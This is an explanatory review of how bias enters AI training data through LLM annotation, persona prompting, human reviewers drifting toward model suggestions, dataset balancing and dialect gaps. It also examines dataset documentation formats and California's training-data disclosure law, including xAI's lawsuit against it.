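Agreement between models is weak evidence too. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 label the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19. The models' labels matched each other (an F1 score of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement) better than either matched the majority label of five people (0.47 and 0.44). Noise in the human labels may explain part of the difference, but the models could also be making the same mistakes.

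### Where a model's habits come from

Some habits probably come from the original training text, which has the skews in sources and filters described earlier. For example, online insults often address their target as "you", so a model could learn to associate that word with toxicity, as a classifier can learn to do with "gay".

Later training adds other biases. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open-weight models with 971 people who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were. For 11 of the models, the researchers also had a version from before instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. When given no persona to adopt, most instruction-tuned models matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and they matched college-educated annotators best.

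On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the models' similarity to white annotators and to Black annotators was 0.089 before instruction tuning and 0.047 after it. Both gaps shrank when the researchers adjusted for the different numbers of annotators per text. The models were generally closest to the oldest annotators before tuning, but most were closest to the youngest after it.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six tasks and linked several of their errors to alignment, the training meant to make models' answers helpful and harmless. Some models avoided labels for harmful content and others overused them. All three shifted their labels for strong political stances towards neutral.

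Models also tend to favour long answers and options that appear early in a list. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* attributes the preference for long answers to training on human preferences, which often rewards length. The preferences of one project's annotators can therefore affect labels in a later dataset that no person annotated.

### Persona prompting

Early tests of personas against real annotators were discouraging. Munir and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Hu and Collier and by Tilman Beck and colleagues, as evidence that personas reproduce only a small part of the variation between people. Occhipinti and colleagues describe the effects in Tilman Beck's study and others as mixed, dependent on the prompt and sometimes negative.

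Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models with and without personas on 692 English and Spanish tweets. Six people had labelled each tweet as sexist or not. Adding a persona lowered accuracy in six of the eight combinations of model and language, raised it in one and made no difference in the other. Most changes were three percentage points or less and could be due to chance, but the larger Llama model's accuracy in Spanish fell from 64% to 58%. Accuracy meant agreement with the majority label, so the test doesn't show whether a persona brought a model's answers closer to those of the group it named.

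The same paper reports that annotators' demographics explain about 8% of the variation in human labels, but its own figures don't support this. It puts the variance between tweets at 33.72, between annotators at 5.54 and between languages at 0.30, and the type of statistical model it uses has a fixed error variance of about 3.29. Tweets therefore account for 79% of the total and differences between annotators for 13%. With languages included, the three make up 92.3%, which is the figure the paper gives. The remaining 8% is the error term. It doesn't measure the influence of demographics, which enter the model separately and aren't part of this calculation.

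Occhipinti and colleagues provide a better test because they compared each persona's answers with ratings from people in the same group. The table shows the instruction-tuned models' results for offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Group's average minus everyone's average | Change in the model's rating with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
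| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the models rated the comments as more offensive when told to answer as a woman. Telling the models to answer as a Black person changed their ratings in the right direction, but by about 50% too much. It also moved their ratings further from Black annotators' actual ratings, lowering similarity by 0.074. This can happen if a model's ratings were already high enough without the persona.

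Personas did help the versions without instruction tuning for every group. All the models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, so leading commercial models might do better. Within this range, though, larger models gained no more from personas than smaller ones.

### People who check a model's suggestions

Human review is an imperfect safeguard because people's answers drift towards the suggestions they see. In an experiment with 410 annotators, Schroeder and colleagues showed some people labels suggested by GPT-4 and showed others none. Without suggestions, majorities of five people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. People who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about each suggestion.

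The drift changed what the data appeared to show. Unassisted annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while those who saw suggestions applied it to 19. GPT-4's measured F1 score also rose from 0.47 to 0.79, because the labels used to test it now resembled its own. Some of the accepted suggestions may have been improvements, since a model can identify a theme that a hurried reader misses, but a developer couldn't tell from the higher score whether they were.

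Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent annotators from drifting toward a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. However, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that student annotators corrected many wrong suggestions.

How well people catch mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, after planting errors in them. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like misread digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the task's rules. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. Every participant saw the supposed AI figures, so the experiment doesn't show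 how many mistakes seeing them caused. But if a model applies a labelling rule differently to text in a particular dialect, that bias is more like an error in understanding the rules than a misread digit, so reviewers may often miss it.

### When errors differ between groups

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of a drug's side effects in which an annotator reads 10,000 patient records. They set the drug's true effect on the chance of a side effect to 1.0 on their statistical model's scale.

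| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects in patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators gave worse estimates of the effect than the least accurate one because their errors differed between the groups being compared. The least accurate annotator's errors were random, but it still underestimated the effect.

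Yang and Wang then had eight models relabel the data from two published studies. In a trial of a literacy programme, scores from all eight models showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human scores. In a study of Russian television, human labels had shown that coverage linked officials to good economic news more than to bad. Labels from two of the models showed the opposite.

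### Correcting model labels with a human sample

Suppose groups A and B each wrote 100,000 comments, and 10% of each group's comments are toxic. A model flags every toxic comment, along with 2% of A's harmless comments and 10% of B's. Its labels are 94.6% accurate, but it labels 11.8% of A's comments and 19.0% of B's as toxic. Researchers can correct this kind of error without having people label everything.

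People now label a random sample from each group. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the correction:

corrected rate = model's rate − average of (model label − human label) in the sample

In a sample of 500 of B's comments, people would find about 45 (9%) that the model had wrongly flagged. Subtracting this 9% from 19.0% gives the true rate of 10%. The typical random error would be about 1.3 percentage points for B and 0.6 for A. With the 500 human labels alone, it would be 1.3 points for both, so adding the model's labels more than halves the error for A but barely reduces it for B. A developer who wants equally precise estimates for both groups therefore needs more human labels for the group that the model labels less accurately.

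Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extend the idea to regressions by calculating a corrected label for every item:

corrected label = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

Here R is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 if not, and π is the probability of choosing that item for human labelling. If people label a random 100 of 10,000 documents, π is 0.01, and each error they find counts 100 times to represent the documents they didn't read. The weights for selection bias work on the same principle. The method works however biased the model is, provided every item had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Better predictions only make the estimates more precise. In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations, the labels were 90% accurate, but without a correction the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about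 40% of the time.

The human sample can be small. In Yue and Vance's simulated audits, 1,000 human labels were enough to reject the rise in toxicity that Haiku's labels had shown. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) reduces the number further by using the model's stated confidence to choose which items people label. Ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, so they are unreliable if developers keep adding labels until they get the result they want. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid when developers stop this way.

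The correction fixes averages and trends, but it doesn't show which of the unchecked comments have wrong labels. A harm filter that used the model's labels would still remove the 9,000 harmless comments from B.

It also can't correct a skew in the human labels. If the annotators mark 5% of B's harmless comments as toxic, the corrected rate for B will be 14.5%, not 10%. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, found in simulations that combining two annotators' answers by majority vote did not solve this, because both tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items. They recommend that experts review a random part of the human sample, with extra attention to disagreements. This works if the experts apply the intended standard, but any skew in their judgements carries over to the result.

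Because the sample is small, a developer can at least choose its annotators carefully. Having five members of group B label each of the 500 comments would take 2,500 answers, compared with 500,000 for all of B's comments.

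## Do balanced or purpose-built datasets produce fair models?

Even a dataset with correct labels may contain few examples from some groups, or apply a label to one group much more often than to another. Developers can try to fix both problems before training. In experiments, these fixes have made models less skewed on some measures, and sometimes less accurate, but considerable skew has remained.

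### The main repairs

The most direct fix is to collect more examples from the missing groups. In the earlier toxicity classifier example, 30% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 5% of all comments. Adding about 5,300 non-toxic comments with the word would bring both shares to 4.7%. As with the smile detector and the job ratings described earlier, more examples can fix a shortage but not skewed labels. They also help little if the records lack the information needed to judge the group.

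Resampling balances a dataset using only the examples a developer already has. Oversampling repeats examples from the smaller group, and undersampling discards examples from the larger one. With 900 documents from group A and 100 from group B, oversampling would use each of B's documents nine times, which adds no new writers. Undersampling would discard 800 of A's documents, leaving 100 from each group.

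Developers can also add copies of examples with the group terms swapped, for example pairing "she is a nurse" with "he is a nurse". This weakens the link between the pronoun and the job. It works only for terms the developer has listed, and it can produce nonsense, such as a pregnant man.

Another approach is to remove the group attribute, for example by deleting the column for race from a table of loan applications. This often fails because other columns serve as proxies. Suppose a postcode alone lets a model guess an applicant's group correctly 80% of the time. A majority vote of three equally accurate clues, with independent errors, would be right about 90% of the time. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) explains that models can reconstruct protected characteristics from such correlated variables. The hospital software described earlier did not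 use race either. Deleting the column also makes it harder to check whether the model treats the groups differently.

### How reweighting works

Reweighting keeps every example but makes some count more in training. A common formula gives each combination of group a and label y the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

The weight for each combination of group and label is how common that combination would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. Suppose groups A and B have 50 people each, and 30 people from A and 10 from B have a positive label, such as "suitable for the job". People in A with a positive label make up 30% of the dataset, but would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% if group and label were unrelated, so their weight is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

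| Group and label | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| A, negative | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| B, positive | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B, negative | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

The weighted share of positive labels is now 40% in both groups, down from 60% in A and up from 20% in B.

However, reweighting does not correct anyone's label. Suppose that 20 people in each group are actually suitable, and that the annotators wrongly accepted 10 from A and wrongly rejected 10 from B. The weighted rate of 40% is then right for both groups, but all 20 wrong labels are still in the data. If the 10 people wrongly rejected from B were the only ones who had taken a career break, the model would still be trained on data in which everyone with a career break has a negative label.

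The earlier weights for selection bias restore the proportions of a real population, whereas these weights make group and label unrelated even if they are related in reality. If the original rates of 60% and 20% were accurate, the reweighted dataset would no longer describe the population. A developer might still prefer it, as with the image search for "CEO", but would need a reason other than accuracy.

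Most research focuses on repairing datasets after collection. Of the 41 studies of specific methods that Deck and colleagues reviewed, 35 modified existing data, six dealt with acquiring new data, and none did both. Only 13 addressed label quality, while 23 removed or gave less weight to examples considered harmful or low-quality. The reviewers suspect that collecting data is less popular because it costs more and its benefits are hard to predict. They classified the methods but did not compare how well they work.

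### Balanced images and gender-skewed predictions

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether balancing images by gender prevents a model from exaggerating the differences in its training data. They used COCO (the hand-annotated image dataset discussed earlier), whose labels name objects, and imSitu, whose labels name actions. To make balanced versions, they removed images until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and women.

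They then trained a second classifier to guess the gender of the person in an image from the object or action labels alone. With equal numbers of men and women, guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. They repeated this with the model's predictions in place of the true labels. Random errors should make gender harder to guess from the predictions than from the true labels, so they also estimated how accurate the guesses would be if the model made just as many errors, but all at random. They define "bias amplification" as how much more accurate the guesses from the model's actual predictions were than this estimate.

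| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender guessed from model's predictions | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Expected with random errors | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Bias amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
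| Model's F1 score | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

Balancing almost removed the information about gender from the labels, but amplification stayed about the same. The model's predictions did reveal less about gender, by 7 percentage points on COCO but only 2 on imSitu. The balanced datasets were also much smaller, which probably explains most of the loss in accuracy. Training on a random, unbalanced sample of the same size would have separated the effect of balance from the effect of size.

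Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on things nobody had labelled. A dataset might show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but with children in many of the cooking pictures. If children appear more often with women elsewhere in the dataset, a model that associates children with cooking will predict cooking too often for women. A curator can't balance children against gender without a label for children, and COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object.

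Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, show how common such cues are. They trained classifiers to tell COCO images of people labelled "female" from those of people labelled "male" while hiding different parts of each picture. The score was how often a classifier correctly ranked a random pair of images, one from each group, so chance was 50%. Classifiers scored 93.4% with the whole image visible and still scored 70.8% with a rectangle covering the person. Even a classifier given only the picture's average colour scored 58.0%, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields and many of the women were photographed close up.

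A result of 58% is a weak signal, and Meister and colleagues point out that whether a gender cue matters depends on what the model is for. But a curator can't remove all such cues by balancing. Even ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and balancing them jointly would require equal numbers of men and women in each.

### Balancing a very large dataset

A more practical method is to balance gender against each feature separately. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, did this while training more than 150 models of the CLIP type, most of them on a billion image-text pairs each. Their algorithm gives each pair a probability q of staying in the dataset, chosen so that two averages are close to zero:

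average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

Here s is 1 if the pair shows a particular gender and 0 if not, π is the target share for that gender, and y is 1 if the pair shows a particular occupation. The first condition sets how often each gender appears, and the second removes the correlation between gender and the occupation. Meeting both conditions required removing only about 10% of the pairs.

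Balancing reduced two kinds of bias, one more easily than the other. The first was a tendency to favour "man" over "woman" when describing images that contain no evidence of gender. This depended mostly on the last data a model saw, so a developer could reduce it by using balanced data for only the final 10% of training. The second, the link between gender and occupation, changed gradually with the time spent on balanced data, so a short period of extra training on such data reduced it much less.

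Balancing the data on more features did not always help. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also removed correlations between gender and possible proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase", the first kind of bias fell further, but the link between gender and occupations became stronger than with simple balancing. They suggest this happened because the algorithm could not satisfy all the conditions at once.

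Balancing also made the models better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. The researchers traced this to the removal of pictures with people in them. People appear in more than 40% of the pictures in one of the matching tests but in few of those in the classification tests.

The best result came from SigLIP, a newer design, trained on 10 billion examples after a filter removed poorly matched image-text pairs. The researchers showed the model a picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, the gap between how often it chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of faces, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of more varied pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and caption matching also improved slightly.

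Balancing therefore doesn't have to make a model worse. But the balanced model still chose one gender about 65% of the time, a gap of 29.9 points, compared with 69% before balancing. The comparison used one model with balancing and one without, so the small gains in accuracy could be due to chance. The researchers call data balancing insufficient for fair behaviour and recommend combining it with other methods and using balanced data from the start of training.

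### A dataset built for fairness testing

A developer who builds a dataset from scratch can include people whom web datasets miss and ask participants how they describe themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sony did this for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). The benchmark contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Everyone who submitted pictures gave consent and can withdraw it later without losing their payment. Sony promises to replace withdrawn images where possible. A generative model painted over bystanders and details such as licence plates, and people then checked every image.

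Participants reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from their faces. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. The project took three years, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025). Nature Asia reports that the researchers acknowledge it was challenging and expensive.

FHIBE was designed for broad coverage rather than to match the world's population. Africa supplies 44.7% of the images, although it has less than a fifth of the world's people, while Europe supplies 4.4%. This is sensible for a test set, which needs enough examples from each group to measure errors. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) states that the dataset's purpose is to evaluate fairness and robustness. The CLIP models described above each learned from about 100,000 times as many images, so FHIBE could not replace their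 training data.

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test models and found that some performed worse on older people, and that some general-purpose models made strongly stereotyped associations with pronouns and ancestry. FHIBE is less useful for testing very specific groups. Its images cover 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, but half have nine images or fewer. With nine images, a single error changes a group's error rate by 11 percentage points.

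### What curators trade away

Few developers have the resources for a project like FHIBE. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. Sony funded the study, and some of the researchers also worked on FHIBE. Most of the curators interviewed were from North America and Europe, so their problems may differ from those of curators elsewhere.

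Many of the curators described a conflict between making a dataset large and checking it carefully. One doubted that people would train models on fair datasets "unless they're very large", but nobody can inspect billions of items closely. Some curators therefore leaned towards small test sets. Another found that making a dataset more diverse in one respect, such as geography, left less room for diversity in others.

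Curators could not solve every problem with money. One offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label radiology images and still struggled to recruit them. Others depended on companies that supplied annotators but would not disclose the annotators' pay or backgrounds. Collecting pictures from regions with poor internet access could mean buying smartphones for the people who take them.

Some curators doubted that synthetic data could fill the gaps, since a generator trained on skewed data may repeat the skew. One curator also questioned whether balance is the right goal when a model will be used in an unbalanced world. The concern is reasonable for a model that estimates how common something is, because balanced training data can distort its estimates. It matters less for a face detector, which should work equally well for every group, however common the group is.

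### Is bias only a data problem?

Meister and colleagues write that fairness researchers generally assume that biases in models originate in their data. There is good reason to think so, because a model learns its associations from examples, and different examples would produce different ones. Deck and colleagues hope that better datasets could make the data itself fair, so that developers would not have to impose fairness on the finished model. Wang and colleagues conclude instead that visual recognition models need more fundamental changes.

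Changing the mix of examples isn't always enough to make a model fair. Suppose an expression is friendly in group B's dialect but insulting in group A's, and a classifier sees only the expression. If most training examples come from A, the classifier will misjudge B's comments. If most come from B, it will misjudge A's. With an equal mix, it can only give both a score of 0.5. To fix this, the developer has to add context to the data, such as the rest of the conversation, and use a classifier that can take it into account.

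Changing the training method can also reduce bias without changing the data. Wang and colleagues added a component that predicted gender from the model's internal features, and penalised the model when those predictions were accurate. On the original COCO data, this reduced bias amplification from 9.9 points to 4.6 and lowered the F1 score by only 1.2. Using the method on the balanced data reduced amplification further, to 2.5, but the F1 score fell to 39.0.

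Meister and colleagues examined a version of this method that hides parts of the image, and found that 76.8% of the hidden pixels were in the background, not on the person. The model may need some of that background to recognise objects.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for dialect gaps at four stages of building and using a language model. She compared texts in Standard American English with versions of them in other dialects, so that differences in meaning would not explain the results. The table shows her findings for African American Language (AAL) and the kinds of data that could plausibly change each one.

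| Stage | Finding for AAL | Data that could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation (splitting text into pieces) | 0.07 more tokens per word on average | The text used to build the tokeniser |
| Pretraining (learning to predict text) | Perplexity about 1.75 times as high | More AAL in the training text |
| Post-training (learning from preferences) | Reward models' preference between dialects varied by task | Preferences from AAL speakers |
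| Inference (answering questions) | Accuracy 1.5 to 5.7 points lower | None directly, since the model has finished training |

Yang found gaps at each stage but trained no models, so the study cannot show which stage causes them. The causes may also overlap, since a model pretrained on little AAL will probably answer questions in AAL less well.

Better data would probably help least with tokenisation. A tokeniser learns common letter sequences from a collection of text, so it may keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three pieces. Adding dialect text to that collection should reduce the difference. But when Yang made nine models read all text letter by letter, the accuracy gap between dialects widened in five and narrowed in four. This suggests that splitting is not the main cause of the gap, although the models had learned with their usual tokenisers and might behave differently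 if trained with another. Not all dialects need more tokens, either, as Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer than Standard American English.

Pretraining offers the clearest opportunity, because AAL is rare in the filtered datasets described earlier. Yang also calculated how training on each text would change a model's parameters. The changes for the same problem in AAL and in Standard American English had a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in Standard American English. Training on standard text may therefore be a poor substitute for training on AAL. However, the models had already finished pretraining, and the unrelated problems may have been similar in style.

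At the post-training stage, the ten reward models that Yang tested scored Standard American English slightly higher on average for programming problems, and AAL slightly higher for logic and planning. Collecting preferences from more AAL speakers might make the scores more consistent, but raising every AAL score to offset an assumed uniform penalty would worsen the skew on some tasks.

Test data can still help developers find unequal performance in a trained model. When reasoning step by step, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the reasoning problems in Standard American English and 88.0% of the same problems in African American Language. A developer who tested it only on the standard versions would have missed the difference.

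## What does dataset documentation reveal, and what does it leave out?

Testing a model can show that it works badly for some group, but not why. To find the cause, a developer needs to know where the training data came from, what the filters removed and who wrote the labels. If other people built the dataset, the developer depends on their documentation, for which researchers have proposed several standard formats.

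### What each format asks

Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. Dataset makers fill it in by answering set questions in each section. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the sections as motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. One question is whether the dataset is a sample of something larger and, if so, whether the sample is representative.

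Bender and Friedman's data statements describe the language variety in a language dataset and the people who wrote and annotated the text. A dataset nutrition label is a shorter summary, modelled on food labels. Google's Data Cards present similar information to teams that work with a dataset. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, a paper by Google researchers, lists six common assumptions that can hide gaps in how models are evaluated.

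All of these are mainly for people to read, which makes it hard to compare thousands of datasets. Croissant is a machine-readable format that major platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle support. It has 10 core fields, such as the licence, and 20 "responsible AI" fields, such as annotator demographics and known biases (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, *CroissantMiner*, 2026). NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, made the responsible AI fields compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026.

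| Format | What makers describe | Skew it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Sources, sampling, filtering and labelling | Selection bias from sources or filters |
| Data statement | Language variety, writers and annotators | Missing dialects, or a narrow annotator pool |
| Nutrition label | A short summary of the contents | Obvious gaps, at a glance |
| Data Card | Contents and decisions, for several kinds of reader | Choices that don't suit a new use |
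| Croissant | 30 machine-readable fields | Missing information across many datasets |

Neither the datasheet nor Croissant includes a question or field for the share of each group's data that filtering kept. A dataset's maker could therefore complete both without mentioning that a filter had discarded most of the text in some dialect.

### The Salamandra datasheet

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) includes a long datasheet for the corpus behind Salamandra, a family of language models for 35 European languages. The datasheet gives the share of each major language, including 39.31% for English and 16.12% for Spanish, and says that the team doubled the weight of Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician and halved the weight of computer code. A reader can calculate from this that Spanish would have made up about 8.4% of the corpus without the changes.

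Hungarian makes up 4.59% of the corpus, nearly as much as German at 4.79%, although German has many times as many speakers. The team says it sampled these languages in proportion to the text it had, so the similar shares reflect what it collected and kept rather than a decision to favour Hungarian.

Salamandra's documentation lists about 80 source datasets by name. One is FineWeb-Edu, whose quality filter disproportionately removed documents in African American Language (AAL). A reader who knows this can expect the English part of the corpus to inherit some of that skew. But the list doesn't give each source's share of the corpus, so the reader can't tell how large the effect is.

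Other answers are less useful. When asked whether the sample is representative and how this was checked, the team gives its sampling weights but doesn't address representativeness. When asked about subpopulations, such as age groups or genders, it says the dataset "does not explicitly identify any". This is understandable for web pages whose authors are unknown, but it means readers can't tell from the datasheet whether women or older people wrote much of the text.

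The datasheet reports that the team excluded every document with a quality score below 0.8. It names the harm filter but gives no threshold for it. It also warns that excessive filtering of adult content may harm "certain demographic groups", but does not estimate how much text about any group the team's own filter removed.

The team can't easily calculate what share of a dialect's documents its filters kept, because it did not save the raw data. Suppose the finished corpus contains 2,000 documents in a regional dialect of Spanish. If the team originally collected 2,500, its filters kept 80% of them. If it collected 20,000, they kept 10%. The finished corpus would be the same in both cases. Without the raw data, the team also can't lower its filtering threshold and recover documents it now thinks it should have kept.

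Some of the lost information can be recovered. The filtering software and many of the sources, including Common Crawl, are public, so someone could run the software on old copies of the sources and estimate the retention rates. That would not work for pages the team crawled itself that have since changed or disappeared.

Outsiders can't examine the finished corpus either, because the Barcelona Supercomputing Center does not plan to release it. They have to rely on the datasheet, which isn't always consistent. In one answer the team promises that it "will ensure regular updates", and in another it says that the dataset "will not be updated". Even so, few developers describe a training corpus in this much detail.

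### What dataset makers report

Annotation is often poorly documented, even for tasks where the annotator's views matter. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages. The documentation for 78 of them (58%) included no annotator demographics. The rest most often included age (33 datasets), gender (33) and language (32), and only three included political leanings. The lack of political data matters because, in Sap and colleagues' study, annotators' politics were more strongly linked than their gender or race to their ratings of anti-Black posts.

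The survey also counted how makers dealt with disagreement between annotators:

| Method | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 48 |
| Asking additional annotators | 27 |
| Discarding disputed items | 9 |
| Discussing them in a meeting | 8 |

Discarding disputed items can make a dataset's documentation misleading. If its makers drop every comment on which annotators disagreed, the remaining labels show perfect agreement. A user who saw only the final agreement figure would think the task had been easy.

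The documentation often left out other basic facts. For 23 datasets, it didn't define hate speech, so users can't tell exactly what the labels should capture. For 69, it didn't report any quality checks or described them unclearly. But it did show that posts for 73 datasets were found by searching for particular keywords or hashtags, an important source of selection bias because these searches can miss hateful posts that use none of those terms.

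The pattern is similar outside hate speech. Arda and colleagues checked which Croissant fields could be filled in from the papers that introduced 602 datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the information, and people reviewed its answers for 102 of the papers. The table shows the share of papers with an answer for each of several fields.

| Field | 102 reviewed papers | 500 unreviewed papers |
|---|---|---|
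| Collection method | 100% | 99% |
| Known limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Number of labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| Annotator demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Collection period | 26% | 21% |
| Handling of missing data | 13% | 5% |

The two columns aren't fully comparable. The field for whether a dataset is still being updated has an answer for 100% of the reviewed papers and 8% of the others. A gap that large probably comes from how the answers were recorded, not from what the papers contain. Some blanks are harmless, since a dataset may have no missing data to handle, while a vague sentence about bias can count as an answer. The researchers favoured heavily downloaded datasets, which tend to be better documented, so the documentation of typical datasets may be worse.

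In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers frequently reported how researchers had recruited annotators and how much the annotators had labelled, but often omitted annotators' pay, training, language proficiency and demographics, as well as how disagreements were resolved. Even careful readers can disagree about what a paper reports. On a test set, two people's agreement with each other was 0.585 (where 1 is perfect), and the model's agreement with the final human labels was 0.606.

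Dataset documentation also tends to cover technical matters more fully than risks. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that data cards covered the structure and collection of datasets well but contained less about privacy, legal issues and limitations. *AI Data Development* (2025), which scored the documentation of several datasets, found that MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records, had a clear purpose but incomplete documentation of patients' consent.

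A good datasheet doesn't help someone who can't tell which dataset a model was trained on. According to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), only 39.35% of the roughly 98,000 Hugging Face models in the study came with any dataset information. The share was 64.93% for models with a linked paper and 35.35% for those without.

Filling in every field of a dataset's documentation doesn't guarantee useful answers. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) scored the documentation of 25 NeurIPS datasets and found that the criteria left a lot of room for interpretation. Some terms also meant different things to machine learning researchers and to archivists.

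It is harder to say whether documentation changes what developers do. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting improved between 2018 and 2025, while the main conferences were introducing a reporting checklist. The checklist may have helped, but researchers were also paying more attention to annotators then. Better reporting also doesn't show that anyone chose different annotators. A direct test would give some developers a flawed dataset with a datasheet and others the same dataset without one, then compare which faults each group noticed and corrected.

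### Compulsory summaries

Some governments now require companies to describe their training data. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022, including free ones. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" on 12 topics. These include the sources of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, when the data was collected, and whether it includes personal information or synthetic data, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

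These 12 topics could expose some selection bias, such as a reliance on old data, but none of them covers who labelled the data. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the law doesn't say how detailed a summary must be or require developers to report on bias. The law sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's unfair competition law.

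The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train general-purpose models, and the European Commission began enforcing this requirement in August 2026. It is separate from Article 10, which covers the quality of data for high-risk systems.

OpenAI's disclosure under the California law shows how little a summary can contain. It groups the data for all of the company's systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader can compare the shares of Hungarian and German using Salamandra's datasheet, but can't make that kind of comparison using OpenAI's categories.

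Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares what AI companies disclose, found in December 2025 that training data was still among the most opaque parts of AI systems. The California law had not yet taken effect, so this finding is a baseline for judging its effects.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now called SpaceXAI, sued California in December 2025. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and the Fifth Amendment by taking its trade secrets without compensation. It also calls the law too vague. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and judge where their biases may come from. With summaries as broad as OpenAI's, people could do very little of this.

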